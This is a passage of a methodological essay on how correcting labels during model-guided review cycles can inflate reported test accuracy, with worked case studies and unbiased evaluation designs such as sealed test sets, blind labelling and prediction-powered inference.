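
### Conditions for a better score

A revised score is most trustworthy if reviewers work blind, they check items where the model and the existing label agree as well as those where they disagree, and the model has learned nothing from their review. Wang and colleagues met the first and last conditions but did not check items where the two agreed. Larson and Leach's volunteers checked every page without seeing a model's answer, but they saw the existing label and may have been reluctant to reject it.

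The benefit of checking items where the model and the original label agree depends on how many label errors the model shares. If reviewers label all 1,000 items blind and get 97% right, with errors independent of the model's, the score is 82.9%, 2.1 points too low. If the same reviewers had seen only the disagreements, the score would have been 86.4%, slightly closer to the true 85.0%. But if the model shared half of the original label errors, reviewing only the disagreements would give 89.2%, while relabelling everything would still give 82.9%. A team seldom knows how many errors its model shares. If it relabels everything, the error in its score depends only on the new labels, and with independent errors the new score is more accurate whenever the reviewers make fewer mistakes than the original labellers.

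Retraining causes a further problem if the training and test labels are corrected in the same way. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, tested this with datasets whose original labels they treated as correct. They introduced errors into the labels, repaired them with six automatic methods and trained models on the results. They then scored each model against both the original test labels and test labels repaired by the same method. For three of the six methods, the repaired test labels made the model look better than it was, and for one they made it look slightly worse. No human reviewer took part, so anchoring can't explain the inflation.

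Cleaning the training labels can still produce a much better model, and a separate test set can show this. When Larson and Leach retrained LayoutLMv3 on their corrected labels, its accuracy on 1,002 pages from other sources rose from 83.7% to 97.2%. Almost all of the gain came from handwritten pages, which the earlier model had usually put in other categories. The team scored both models against the same labels, so the rise can only have come from better predictions.

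## What have published studies done with their test labels?

When a team relabels its data, it may calculate its headline accuracy using the original test labels or the revised ones, and often only the methods section makes clear which. The studies below differ in who rechecked the test items, what they could see, and whether the model then trained on the results of that review. A study's design can permit inflation without its score being inflated, so it also matters which figures would show whether it is.

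### Revising training and test labels together

For *Phenotyping Alfalfa (Medicago sativa L.) Root Structure Architecture*, three researchers labelled 617 images of alfalfa roots from Minnesota and 264 from Oklahoma as taproot, branched or intermediate. They gave each image the majority label. The team then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on measurements such as root length and number of branches. They tested it by cross-validation, in which each image is held out for testing in turn. After that, they ran review cycles on the images where prediction and label differed, until the forest's accuracy passed 80%.

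The researchers changed 195 Minnesota labels over six rounds, and accuracy on those images rose from 65% to 85%. They changed 78 Oklahoma labels over four rounds, and accuracy rose from 64% to 83%. In each set, they changed nearly a third of the labels. The methods section doesn't mention blinding. Repeated reviews can raise a score above 80% regardless of how good the model is.

The team also trained ResNet-18, a neural network that works from the image itself, on the Minnesota data, which provides a partial check on the new labels. It scored 70.0% with the original labels and 67.9% with the revised ones. If the new labels simply described the roots better, its score should have risen too. It improved on intermediate roots (from 29% to 65%) but got worse on the other two classes. The reviewers may have moved the labels towards what the random forest predicted from the measurements, or the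 revised set may contain more of the difficult intermediate roots.

The team also trained ResNet-18 on the Minnesota images and tested it on the Oklahoma ones, using different combinations of labels.

| Training labels (Minnesota) | Test labels (Oklahoma) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 44.7% |
| Revised | Original | 45.8% |
| Original | Revised | 49.1% |
| Revised | Revised | 57.6% |

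Revised training labels alone added 1.1 points, which is within chance variation for 264 images. Nearly all of the 12.9-point rise appeared only when the test labels changed as well. The original Oklahoma labels may have been too poor to reveal a real improvement. Or the two revised sets may agree because the same people revised both after looking at a random forest's errors. The team could find out by having new experts label a random sample of the Oklahoma images blind, then scoring all the networks against those labels.

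In another experiment, the team pooled both collections and kept only the 608 images whose labels its software rated most reliable. ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 63.7% to 74.8%. But the team removed the other 273 images from the test data as well as the training data. Images with doubtful labels are often the hard ones, so the higher score was measured on an easier task.

Momenpour and Abu Mallouh (2025), in *Optimizing CNN-Based Diagnosis of Knee Osteoarthritis*, relabelled their data without a reviewer. They used a public collection of knee X-rays, each graded from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe). A neural network trained on the original labels predicted a grade for every image. Cleanlab, a program that uses such predictions to find labels that are probably wrong, then suggested new grades, which they adopted in the training, validation and test sets. They trained a new network of the same type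 on the relabelled data.

The original network scored 66.4% on the original test labels, and the new one scored 82.1% on the revised test labels. The paper presents the second figure as a new record, above the 69% another team had reached on this collection. No radiologist checked the changes, a limitation the paper acknowledges. When the software flagged a test image because the network was wrong, nobody could reject the suggestion, so α for these images was 1.

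The software changed 11.5% of the training labels, 22.1% of the test labels (366 of 1,656) and 26.0% of the validation labels. If the labels were about equally reliable in all three sets, label errors alone can't explain the difference. The network had already learned from the training labels, so its predictions were less likely to contradict them. It also made more mistakes on new images, and the software probably recorded some of these mistakes as corrections.

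Momenpour and Abu Mallouh also compared the two networks on the original test labels and found no significant difference (p = 0.076). They don't give the new network's accuracy on those labels or say which network was ahead. If exactly one network was right on 200 to 600 of the images, this p-value implies a gap of about 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points. Momenpour and Abu Mallouh suggest that errors in the original labels hide the improvement. Such errors would shrink a real gain, but even if 22% of the original labels were wrong, a true gain of 15.7 points would still appear as roughly 9 to 11 points, provided that the label errors were independent of the networks' mistakes. They could publish the missing accuracy without collecting new data. Checking whether the new grades are right would require radiologists to grade a random sample of test images blind, including some that the software left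 alone.

*Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) uses a similar design in AI safety. It describes a filter that screens a language model's inputs and outputs for toxic or sexist content, private data and prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack the model). The team collected public datasets whose labels often came from simple keyword matching, then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge every item and explain its reasoning.

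Gemini's label differed from the original on 20.9% of 48,218 texts and 20.3% of 17,004 images. These totals equal the training and test sets combined, so the test items went through the same process. For 9,738 of the 10,079 texts with differing labels, the original label was "violation" and Gemini's was "acceptable". The team audited samples of the proposed changes and then set general rules, which allowed changes in both directions for texts but only from acceptable to violation for images.

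The filter trained on these labels and on Gemini's explanations, so it may have learned Gemini's labelling tendencies, which the test labels also reflected. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that this can make a model look better than it is. Avinash and colleagues report that their filter outperforms WildGuard, LlamaGuard-4 and GPT-4.1, but the shared tendencies could also distort that comparison, because none of those models learned from this set of Gemini's judgements.

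The new labels may still be much better than the old ones, since keyword matching is a crude way to identify abuse. The team could measure how much of the lead is real by scoring every filter on a few hundred test items labelled by people who had seen neither Gemini's answer nor the original label.

### Blind experts who saw only disputed cases

The choice of cases to review can favour the model even when the reviewers are blind and can't copy its predictions. Dindorf, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence Using Counterfactual Explanations*, trained classifiers to recognise a hunched upper back or a hollow lower back from body measurements. One of four experts had originally assessed each of the 1,149 people. Cleanlab flagged test labels that looked wrong, and two experts rated those people again without seeing the original label. When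 the two disagreed, a third expert decided.

| | Hunched back | Hollow back |
|---|---|---|
| Labels flagged | 130 | 110 |
| Labels changed | 112 (86%) | 98 (89%) |
| Score on original labels | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Score on revised labels | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Dindorf and colleagues published their classifiers' scores on both the original and the revised test labels. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. It was higher on the revised labels, and because the classifiers never trained on those labels, the whole rise comes from the change in test labels. They conclude that about 10% of the original labels were wrong and that the original scores underestimated the classifiers.

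Many of the changes were probably right. Experts guessing between two classes would have changed about half of the flagged labels, and these experts changed almost nine in ten. But they may have had much the same information as the classifiers. The original experts had inspected each person as well as the measurements, whereas the second group answered a digital survey that showed the data with the person's age and sex, which the classifiers also used. Experts who rely on the same few numbers as a classifier may arrive at the same label even when someone looking at the patient would not.

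Nobody rated the other 1,019 people again for a hunched back. Dindorf and colleagues cite a study in which 28 clinicians judging posture from photographs agreed only weakly with each other (a kappa of 0.16) and moderately with their own earlier ratings (0.50). If a second blind rating reversed 11% of the unflagged labels, as many labels would move away from the classifier as moved towards it. The real share is probably lower because the unflagged cases should be clearer. Rating a random sample of them again would give an estimate.

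The same problem arises with experienced pathologists. Neto, Montezuma and colleagues (2024), in *An interpretable machine learning system for colorectal cancer diagnosis from pathology slides*, tested a model that sorts bowel tissue into three classes: no abnormal growth, low-grade lesions and high-grade lesions. The model agreed with the label on 819 of 900 test slides. Two pathologists then reread the other 81 blind. Where their reading differed from the original label, they discussed the slide and sometimes consulted a third pathologist. They sided with the model on 22 slides, which raised its accuracy from 91.0% to 93.4% without any retraining on the new labels.

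The pathologists changed only 27% of the labels they reviewed, so they clearly weren't just approving the model's answers. But according to the paper, some pathologists will call a borderline slide low-grade and others will call it high-grade. A second reading will therefore reverse some labels by chance. Nobody reread the other 819 slides, where any reversal would have counted against the model. If a second reading had changed 2.7% of those labels, the whole gain would have disappeared.

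### How revising one model's errors tilts a comparison

Neto and colleagues used the new labels to rescore all the algorithms they compared, although they had reviewed the errors of only one. This can favour the reviewed model even if the reviewers are blinded and never make a mistake.

Suppose 40 of 900 slide labels are wrong and two models, A and B, are equally accurate. Each model classifies 30 of the 40 mislabelled slides correctly and repeats the wrong label on the other 10. Reviewers who make no mistakes then check only the slides where A's answer differs from the label.

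| Mislabelled slides | Number | Change in A's score | Change in B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 22 | +22 | +22 |
| Only A right | 8 | +8 | −8 |
| Only B right | 8 | Not reviewed | Not reviewed |
| Neither right | 2 | Not reviewed | Not reviewed |
| **Total** | **40** | **+30** | **+14** |

B loses credit on eight slides where it repeated the wrong label. A keeps credit for the same kind of mistake because the reviewers never see those slides. A scores 16 slides, or 1.8 points, higher than B, though the two models are equally good. This gap is twice the number of mislabelled slides that only A gets right, so it grows as the models become less alike.

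In the colorectal study, the reviewed model finished with 841 correct slides. The next best was iMIL4Path, an earlier model from the same research group, with 822. The paper doesn't give iMIL4Path's score on the original labels. Relabelling added one to its score for each of the 22 relabelled slides where it had predicted the new class and subtracted one where it had predicted the old class, so its original score could have been anywhere from 800 to 844, compared with 819 for the reviewed model. Assuming iMIL4Path predicted one of those two classes on every relabelled slide, the reviewed model was already ahead if iMIL4Path had predicted the new class on at least 13 of them. Otherwise, the review reversed the ranking.

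The paper reports no significant difference between the two models on this test set (p = 0.166). The published test statistic would require exactly one model to be wrong on about 169 slides, but the two models made only 137 errors in total on the revised labels. The team may have run the test on different labels.

Other results in the paper support the new model without this problem. On 232 slides from a public American archive, it was right on 84.9% and iMIL4Path on 71.6%. On 100 recent cases from routine practice, both scored 89%. The team validated the archive's labels but describes no second review based on the model's errors. With iMIL4Path's predictions for the 22 relabelled slides, a reader could recover its original score. A fair comparison on revised labels would also need a blind reading of the slides that the other models got wrong.

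A shared dataset can also carry bias from one project to later ones. *VModA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that asks existing vision-language models whether an image breaks a given rule. With one of these models, the system classed 82 images as normal although a test set labelled them pornographic. Three authors reviewed the images and judged that 62 were normal, or at least not pornographic. They also reviewed 43 images that the system had classed as normal in a collection of bloody scenes, and agreed with it on 30. They reviewed these categories themselves to avoid exposing other people to the images. The paper doesn't say that they worked blind, and they had an obvious interest in the outcome.

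But they don't seem to have used these corrections to raise their published score. The system's accuracy on the bloody scenes was 96.7%, which matches 43 errors on 1,305 images with the original labels. Changing the 30 labels would have raised it to 99.0%. The team sent its corrections to the datasets' maintainers, and two datasets have confirmed updates. This is useful, but future systems may now compete on test sets that were corrected only where this system disagreed with the labels. For two collections of hateful or harmful memes, Bao and colleagues ran the system with four different models and flagged images on which at least three contradicted the label. Eighty annotators reviewed the 1,172 flagged images. Using four models makes the result depend less on any one of them, but it still misses wrong labels that most of the four repeat.

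*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a language-model benchmark that tests whether a model can choose the right dictionary meaning of a word in a sentence. A panel of models selected 363 items for review and highlighted candidate answers, and people then changed 211 labels. On those 211 items, the new labels changed 190 of GPT-5.5's answers from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. The paper argues that a model that had memorised the old public labels should have lost accuracy after the corrections. This evidence would be stronger if the items had been chosen at random. If the panel flagged items because its own answers contradicted the labels, wrong labels that the models had memorised would rarely have come up for review.

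Reviewing the errors of many models reduces the bias toward any one of them. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) inspected every error by every model it tested, so no tested model had an advantage from being the only one reviewed. Bad labels or bad questions accounted for most of the errors on most of the original benchmarks. A model tested later could still be penalised if it correctly contradicts a wrong label that all the earlier models matched.

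*From Small to Large* (2026) reports an audit of medical exam questions, including some that every model answered correctly. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, checked 445 questions on which the leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve tested models missed, and 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve got right. It saw neither the models' answers nor which group a question came from. A second reviewer was then told to defend the published answer. Together they rejected 125 questions, and removing these raised every model's accuracy by two to three points but barely changed their ranking. An AI auditor may share the other models' mistakes, so the team released the rejected questions for clinicians to check.

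What reviewers can see also matters. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics doctoral students reviewed 250 answers that automatic grading had rejected. They saw the model's answer, the reference solution and a preliminary review written by an AI. Of the 196 questions that two students reviewed, they classified 71% the same way, but both had seen the same AI review. In contrast, *Physics* (2025), a set of university problems, checked reference answers by solving the problems independently where two language models had agreed on a different answer. Of 157 such reference answers, a first check found 8 apparent errors and a second confirmed 6. The two benchmarks may simply differ in quality, but the second result shows that models can agree on an answer that differs from the reference and usually be wrong.

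### Fixed test labels and a reused holdout

A team that never changes its test labels avoids these problems, but it can still let the test set guide its work. Vizcarra, Pearce and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a generalizable machine learning workflow for neurodegenerative disease staging*, trained a detector for protein tangles in brain tissue. This project is separate from the tangle study in which an expert annotated the test data again. A doctoral student marked the tangles in 28 holdout regions, and an expert checked the marks. These labels stayed the same throughout the cycles, but the team used the holdout score to decide when to stop.

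In each cycle, the detector marked tangles in the training regions. The team took the 25 regions where it was least confident, corrected its marks by hand and trained a new detector. The reviewers weren't blind, but their corrections affected only the training data. Macro-F1 on the holdout regions rose from 0.53 after the first cycle to 0.58 after the fifth, then stopped improving. The team ended the process after eight cycles.

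The best detector was trained only on the 200 corrected regions and scored 0.62. Before the cycles, a detector trained on labels that combined several models' answers had scored 0.59. The team had also used the holdout regions to choose which models to combine and to compare eight rules for combining them. Scores varied by about 0.02 between training runs, so lucky choices could account for some of the 0.03 gain. Any inflation is probably small, and scoring the final detector once on new regions would measure it.

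A later step in the project carries a different risk. The team built a second model that uses the detector's tangle counts to predict a patient's Braak stage, a measure of how far the tangles have spread through the brain. They trained it on the 59 holdout patients and tested it on 52 others, whose stages five experts had already assessed. But the detector had trained on regions from those 52 patients' slides, so its counts may have been more accurate for them than they would be for new patients.

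The predicted stages agreed with the experts' about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Agreement was poor on 23 patients from another university. Vizcarra and colleagues plausibly suggest differences in staining as a reason, but the reuse of the 52 patients may also have contributed to the gap. Testing on patients from the original university whose data neither model had used would help separate the two explanations.

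### The cases compared

| Case | Who reviewed which test items | Blind? | Test labels changed | Trained on revised labels? | Scores reported | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfalfa roots | Researchers, images the model got wrong | Not stated | 195 of 617 and 78 of 264 | Yes | On both label sets | Upwards |
| Knee X-rays | Nobody; software changed labels | No reviewer | 366 of 1,656 | Yes | Old model on old labels, new model on new labels | Upwards |
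| Safety filter | Gemini, all items; the team checked samples | Not stated | About a fifth of texts disputed, training and test combined | Yes | Comparison with rival filters | Upwards, and in favour of the new filter |
| Posture | Experts, flagged cases | Yes, to the original label | 112 and 98 of 1,149 | No | On both label sets | Upwards |
| Colorectal slides | Pathologists, one model's 81 errors | Yes, at first reading | 22 of 900 | No | Both label sets for the reviewed model, revised only for rivals | Upwards, and in favour of the reviewed model |
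| Image moderation | Three authors, pornographic and bloody images the system missed | Not stated | None in the score for bloody scenes | No training | On original labels for bloody scenes | None in that score; possible tilt for later users |
| Brain tangles | Nobody, once the labels were fixed | Not applicable | None | Yes, training labels only | On fixed holdout labels | Slightly upwards, from repeated use of the holdout |

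## Which evaluation designs prevent the inflation?

A team can keep its test set out of the review cycles or let reviewers correct the test labels in a way that doesn't favour the model. Keeping the test set out is simpler, but the team has to do it before the first cycle. A team that has already started relabelling can often still get an unbiased score, though it will need more expert time.

### Sealing the test set before the first cycle

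A *sealed test set* is one that the team finalises before the first relabelling cycle. The team uses neither its examples nor its labels in any cycle. Setting one up takes four steps.

1. Sort all the data into near-duplicate groups, for example by patient, source or image similarity.
2. Draw whole groups at random until the test set is large enough.
3. Store the test items where reviewers and training code can't reach them.
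4. Run every cycle on the remaining data, with a separate validation set for choosing between models.

The search for near-duplicates has to cover training and test data together. *Improving ML Performance via Data Curation with Train vs Test Splits*, a tutorial for the label-checking software Cleanlab, does this with a table of student grades. The software flagged 100 of 749 rows as near-duplicates, and 14 training rows were exact copies of test rows. The tutorial deletes those training rows and leaves the test set unchanged. It keeps the inexact matches, which would be a mistake in a dataset with several scans per patient.

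Sealing the test set keeps its items out of training and prevents the model's predictions from influencing its labels. It doesn't correct labels that were already wrong, and these can hide real progress. Suppose a model makes the same mistake as the label on 40 of the 80 mislabelled items in the 1,000-item test set, and its true and measured accuracy are both 85.0%. After the team cleans its training labels, the next model gets those 40 items right. True accuracy rises to 89.0%, but measured accuracy falls to 81.0% because the sealed labels are still wrong. Cleanlab warns that teams who fix only their training labels may see no improvement on the test set.

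A sealed test set can also leak through its scores if the team checks them often. The team can limit this by agreeing in advance how many times to run the test and asking someone outside the project to run it and return only the score. Once reviewers have studied the errors, the test set has become a validation set and the team needs a new test set. Because developers can't investigate their test failures, they have to look for similar failures in the validation data, which needs its own labels.

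### Labelling the test set blind

The labels in a sealed test set stay fixed, so they need to be good from the start. *Blind labelling* means the labeller sees neither the model's prediction nor any existing label. In the usual design, two experts label every item independently, and a third, also blind to the model, decides the cases where they differ.

Suppose two experts label every item in a two-class task, and each is right 95% of the time and errs independently. They will disagree on 9.5% of items and make the same mistake on 0.25%. If a third expert with the same accuracy, who also errs independently, settles the disagreements, about 0.7% of the final labels will be wrong, compared with 5% for a single expert. Labelling 1,000 items this way takes about 2,095 readings, or 23 hours at the 40 seconds per report that Fink and colleagues timed.

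Second and third expert opinions won't remove every labelling mistake, because some cases mislead nearly everyone. If one expert mislabels 50 of 1,000 items and 30 of those are such cases, the extra opinions won't correct those 30. The model may make the same 30 mistakes, particularly if the same experts labelled its training data. Recruiting test labellers who didn't label the training data helps a little.

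### Doctors who trained a text classifier

*A method for rapid machine learning development for data mining* (Bull, Honan and colleagues, 2023) combines several of these safeguards. It describes two classifiers built for medical records from Australia's Northern Territory. One sorted death certificates by whether they mentioned a stroke and, if so, whether a blocked artery or bleeding had caused it. The other sorted 12,039 air-ambulance flights into five hospital specialties, using short notes such as "Bite to toe".

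Two specialists wrote the coding rules for difficult cases. For example, a certificate that mentioned both kinds of stroke was coded as a blocked artery unless the bleed was clearly the final event and came three months later. Two experts then labelled a test set independently, discussed their disagreements and took any they couldn't resolve to a third expert. The test set stayed the same throughout the project, was never used for training and was hidden from the people labelling the training data.

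Doctors then reviewed the model's predictions for the remaining records in cycles. In each cycle they confirmed some of the uncertain predictions, corrected the wrong ones and retrained the model with a button. About 12 seconds later they saw new predictions and a new score on the test set. The whole process took 124 minutes for the death certificates and 144 minutes for the flights. The doctors saw predictions as they worked, so anchoring may have affected the training labels, but it couldn't affect the test labels.

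The doctors saw the test score after every round and continued until they were satisfied, which could have made that score slightly too high. The headline results come from a separate sample of new records, which two experts labelled after the last round without seeing the model's predictions. The model was right on 142 of 150 death certificates (94.7%) and 231 of 250 flights (92.4%). With only 150 certificates, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure is about 90% to 97%.

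The team sampled 50 records from each of the three classes the model predicted, so 94.7% is the precision averaged over the three classes, not the share of all certificates that the model gets right. The sample is also a poor check for missed strokes, even though all 50 "no stroke" predictions were correct. If the model put 29,000 of 30,000 certificates in that class and 1% of them (290) did mention a stroke, a random 50 would still contain none of the 290 about 60% of the time. Drawing more records from the largest class, and weighting each class by its size, would give better estimates of overall accuracy and of missed strokes.

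### Drawing test data after the last cycle

Any team can prevent leakage, even if it used its earlier test set carelessly, by labelling a fresh test sample after its relabelling cycles end. It freezes the model, draws items at random from data no reviewer has seen, removes near-duplicates of training items, has the rest labelled blind and scores the model once. The model can't have adapted to these items because they were chosen after it was frozen.

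The main drawback of a fresh sample is the labelling, which has to be repeated for each new model that needs an independent score. For a model with 85% accuracy, a sample of 300 items gives a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, and 1,000 items give 2.2 points. A fresh sample also can't reveal mistakes that the model and the labellers both make.

Testing on data from a later period or another site further protects against inflation, because that data is less likely to contain near-duplicates of the training data. But the score also depends on how well the model handles the new setting. If accuracy falls from 90% to 75% at a second hospital, the original score may have been inflated, or the second hospital may use different scanners. A team can separate the two effects by also testing on fresh items from the original hospital. If the model scores 88% there, about 2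 of the 15 points could be inflation, and the other 13 reflect the change of hospital.

### Checking training labels with out-of-fold predictions

After setting the test set aside, a team still has to find the wrong labels in its training data, and a model that has memorised those labels is little help. Suppose 800 of 10,000 training labels are wrong in a two-class task. A model that has memorised 90% of the wrong labels will contradict at most 80 of them. Out-of-fold predictions that are right 85% of the time, with errors independent of the labelling errors, will contradict 680.

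Chatterjee, Muñoz-Jaramillo and Lamb (2022), in *Efficient labeling of solar flux evolution videos by a deep learning model*, used this method on videos of magnetic regions on the Sun. The task was to tell whether each region had emerged on the visible side or rotated into view from the far side. The original labels were crude because they depended only on where on the Sun's disc a catalogue had first recorded the region.

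The team divided 2,032 videos from January to October of the years 1996 to 2011 into five two-month blocks. They trained five neural networks, each on four of the blocks, and used each network to check the labels in the block it hadn't trained on. They watched the videos where the network's prediction differed from the label, corrected the labels they judged wrong and retrained all five networks. In later rounds they watched only videos with new mismatches. They stopped after four rounds, having checked about half of the videos by hand.

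They then watched all the videos on which the networks and the labels agreed, which few projects do, and found that about 10% of these labels were wrong. People had already checked roughly half of the labels in this group. If the checked labels were all correct, about one in five of the unchecked ones was wrong. A team that measured accuracy against such labels would count all of these shared mistakes as correct answers.

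Out-of-fold predictions don't prevent this, because they only stop a network from repeating a label it has memorised. If the catalogue contains the same kind of mistake all year round, a network can learn it from four blocks and repeat it in the fifth. The stopping rule didn't prevent it either. The team stopped when at least two-thirds of the new disagreements were label errors, so the reviewers were still finding mistakes at a high rate.

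Labels can also carry information from one round to the next. *Iterative Label Improvement* (Haase-Schütz, Stal and colleagues, 2020) describes an automatic method that splits the data in two. A model trained on part A labels part B, and a new model trained on part B relabels part A. The second model has never trained on part A, but its training labels came from a model that did, so a mistake in A's labels can return through B's. The paper suggests using new data in each round, which avoids the problem but needs more data. The solar project used the same five blocks in every round, so its blocks were indirectly linked in a similar way.

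For its final test, the solar team had set aside all the videos from November and December. It split by month because videos recorded close together can show almost the same structures, so a random split would overestimate accuracy. A region visible in late October may still be visible in early November, so a gap of a few weeks would have separated the two sets more fully. The networks scored 83% on the test months. The paper describes relabelling only for January to October. If the test labels were still the crude ones, the true accuracy may well be higher.

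### Correcting a test set without favouring the model

A team that has only one test set, and knows that many of its labels are wrong, can still estimate the true accuracy if reviewers check some of the agreements as well as the disagreements. For the 1,000-item test set, the procedure is as follows.

1. Take all 206 items on which the model and the original label disagree.
2. Add a random sample of the 794 items on which they agree, say 200.
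3. Shuffle the 406 items together, hide the labels and predictions, and have experts label them blind.
4. Count the disagreements on which the model was right and the sampled agreements on which it was wrong, and scale up the second number to all 794 agreements.

Shuffling matters because a reviewer who knows that an item is disputed also knows that either the model or the label must be wrong. If the experts make no mistakes, they will find that the model was right in 68 of the 206 disagreements. The 794 agreements contain 12 shared errors, so a sample of 200 will contain about 3. Scaled up, 3 in 200 comes to 11.9 in 794, which gives:

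accuracy = (794 − 11.9 + 68) / 1,000 = 85.0%

The scaling is essential. If the team corrected only the labels that reviewers found to be wrong, it would subtract 3 errors instead of 12 and get a score of 85.9%.

Three errors in a sample of 200 give only a rough estimate. At the 95% level, they are consistent with 4 to 31 errors among the 794 agreements, which puts the model's accuracy on these 1,000 items between 83.1% and 85.8%. Even a sample with no errors would be consistent with up to about ten among the 794. Accuracy on new data is less certain still, because the 1,000 items are themselves a sample. The table gives the approximate 95% margin for new data.

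| Agreements checked | Total items reviewed | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 306 | ±2.8 |
| 200 | 406 | ±2.5 |
| 400 | 606 | ±2.3 |
| 794 | 1,000 | ±2.2 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few hundred agreements. If the team instead used its 406 reviews on a random sample of the whole test set and ignored the original labels, the margin of error would be ±3.5 points.

The experts need to be very accurate, because most agreements are correct and an expert who wrongly rejects one makes it look like a shared error. If experts are wrong 3% of the time, independently of the model, the estimated accuracy falls from 85.0% to 82.9%. With the two-plus-one design described above and an error rate of 0.7%, the estimate is 84.5%.

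The FDA accepts this kind of design for diagnostic tests. In its guidance, it suggests applying the reference standard either to a random subset of all patients or to every disagreement plus a random sample of agreements. The second design over-represents disagreements, so the ordinary formulas for sensitivity and specificity give biased answers. In the FDA's example of 220 patients, a random sample of 60 agreements would contain two of the seven shared mistakes on average, enough to show that the revised score was too high. Most of the seven were missed cases, so a laboratory mainly interested in sensitivity should sample more heavily from patients who tested negative on both tests.

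To compare two models, reviewers need to check every item on which either model disagrees with the label, plus a sample of the items on which both agree with it. In the earlier example of 900 slides, reviewing only model A's disagreements put it 16 slides ahead of an equally good model B. Reviewing both models' disagreements would leave uncorrected only the two wrong labels that both models repeated. These raise both scores equally, so neither model would be ahead.

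Evans, Guttman and colleagues credit the idea of checking a portion of the cheap labels to Tenenbein, who proposed *double sampling* in papers from 1970 to 1972. In this design, a cheap but fallible method classifies every item, and an infallible method also classifies a portion of them. The overlap shows how often the cheap method is wrong in each direction, and the statistician uses those error rates to correct the result for the full sample.

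### Combining many cheap labels with a few expert ones

*Prediction-powered inference* applies the same idea to predictions from any machine-learning system. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a way to estimate averages and other quantities from many predictions and a small number of trusted measurements. For an average, the estimate is:

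*estimate* = (average prediction on the large set) − (average of prediction minus truth on the small set)

The second term, called the *rectifier*, measures how far off the predictions are. The estimate is right on average even when the predictions are poor, and good predictions make it more precise. The paper notes that survey statisticians already knew this formula for averages as the "difference estimator".

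When measuring a classifier's accuracy, a team can use agreement with a cheap label to predict whether the classifier is right. Suppose the team has 20,500 items not used in training, all with original labels of the usual quality. Experts label a random 500 of them blind.

- On the other 20,000 items, the classifier agrees with the original label 79.4% of the time.
- On the 500, it agrees with the original label on 397 items (79.4%) and with the experts on 425 (85.0%).
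- The rectifier is 79.4% − 85.0%, or −5.6 points, so the estimate is 79.4% + 5.6, or 85.0%.

The expert labels alone would give the same 85.0%, but with a margin of ±3.1 points. Adding the non-expert labels reduces the margin to ±2.5, and a refinement called PPI++, which adjusts how much weight those labels get, reduces it to ±2.1. Without the non-expert labels, the team would need almost 1,100 expert labels to reach ±2.1. Nobody changes the original labels, so relabelling can't shift them towards the model's answers.

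Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* when the method fails. The expert-labelled items must be a random sample from the same population as the other items, so a team can't reuse labels from a disagreement review, where reviewers saw items because they looked wrong. The model must also not have trained on the expert-labelled items, a mistake they call "double-dipping". In tests with housing data, double-dipping produced confidence intervals that were too narrow. In a review cycle, it would also make the accuracy estimate too high. A team with no separate data can use a variant of the method based on out-of-fold predictions.

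Model predictions also have to be reasonably informative to be worth using. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ beats using the expert labels alone only if the correlation between predictions and truth exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of expert labels. With 50 expert labels, the threshold is 0.14. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found only a marginal gain from PPI++ when it estimated human preferences using language models' preferences, which correlated weakly with people's. The gain was larger when the researchers used only the predictions for comparisons on which the language models were likely to match people.

 

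### Recent uses in AI evaluation

Researchers now use these methods to evaluate AI systems whose output people would otherwise judge by hand. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compares translation systems by combining automatic scores for many sentences with human scores for a few. It shows that the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the difference in two systems' automatic scores and the difference in their human scores. A correlation of 0.63 would save about 40% of the human work. Even a metric that tends to rank outputs backwards can help, because the human scores show the direction of its error.

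Experts' time is better spent on items where the cheap rating is likely to be wrong. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) gives an unbiased way to do this. Its estimator starts from each item's cheap rating. If an expert also rates the item, the estimator adds the expert's rating minus the cheap one, divided by the probability that the item would go to an expert.

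The sampled-agreement method is a special case. Disagreements go to an expert with probability 1 and agreements with probability 200/794, so each shared error found counts as 3.97 errors, and the estimate is again 85.0%. The estimator works only if every item has some chance of going to an expert. Disagreement-only review never sends agreements to an expert, so weighting cannot correct for the errors among them.

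The same paper gives a formula for the share of items to send to experts if the team picks them at random:

*p* = √(*r* × *E* / (*V* − *E*))

Here *r* is the cost of a cheap rating divided by the cost of an expert one, *E* is the average squared difference between the two ratings, and *V* is the variance of the expert ratings. With the running example's error rates, *E* is 0.08 and *V* is 0.1275, so if an expert rating costs 100 times as much as a cheap one, the team should send about 13% of items to experts. If the cheap ratings are too inaccurate, it is best to have experts rate everything.

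Other work deals with practical obstacles. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Poulet and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas and software for calculating in advance how many expert labels a study needs. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) covers evaluations with many related tasks and only a handful of expert labels for each, and uses labels from the other tasks to narrow the confidence intervals. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) gives a method for ranking language models when earlier results determine which pairs people compare next. Review cycles also choose items based on earlier results, so a team that wants to use its cycle data for evaluation would need a method that accounts for this.

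### When the class definitions change

None of these designs works if the test labels follow a different rule from the one the model is now learning. For example, a team might decide partway through to ignore lymphocytes mostly cut off by the edge of a patch, which reverses the correct class of 40 of the 1,000 test patches. If a model is then trained under the new rule, it might follow that rule on 30 of the 40 patches and give the old answer on the other 10.

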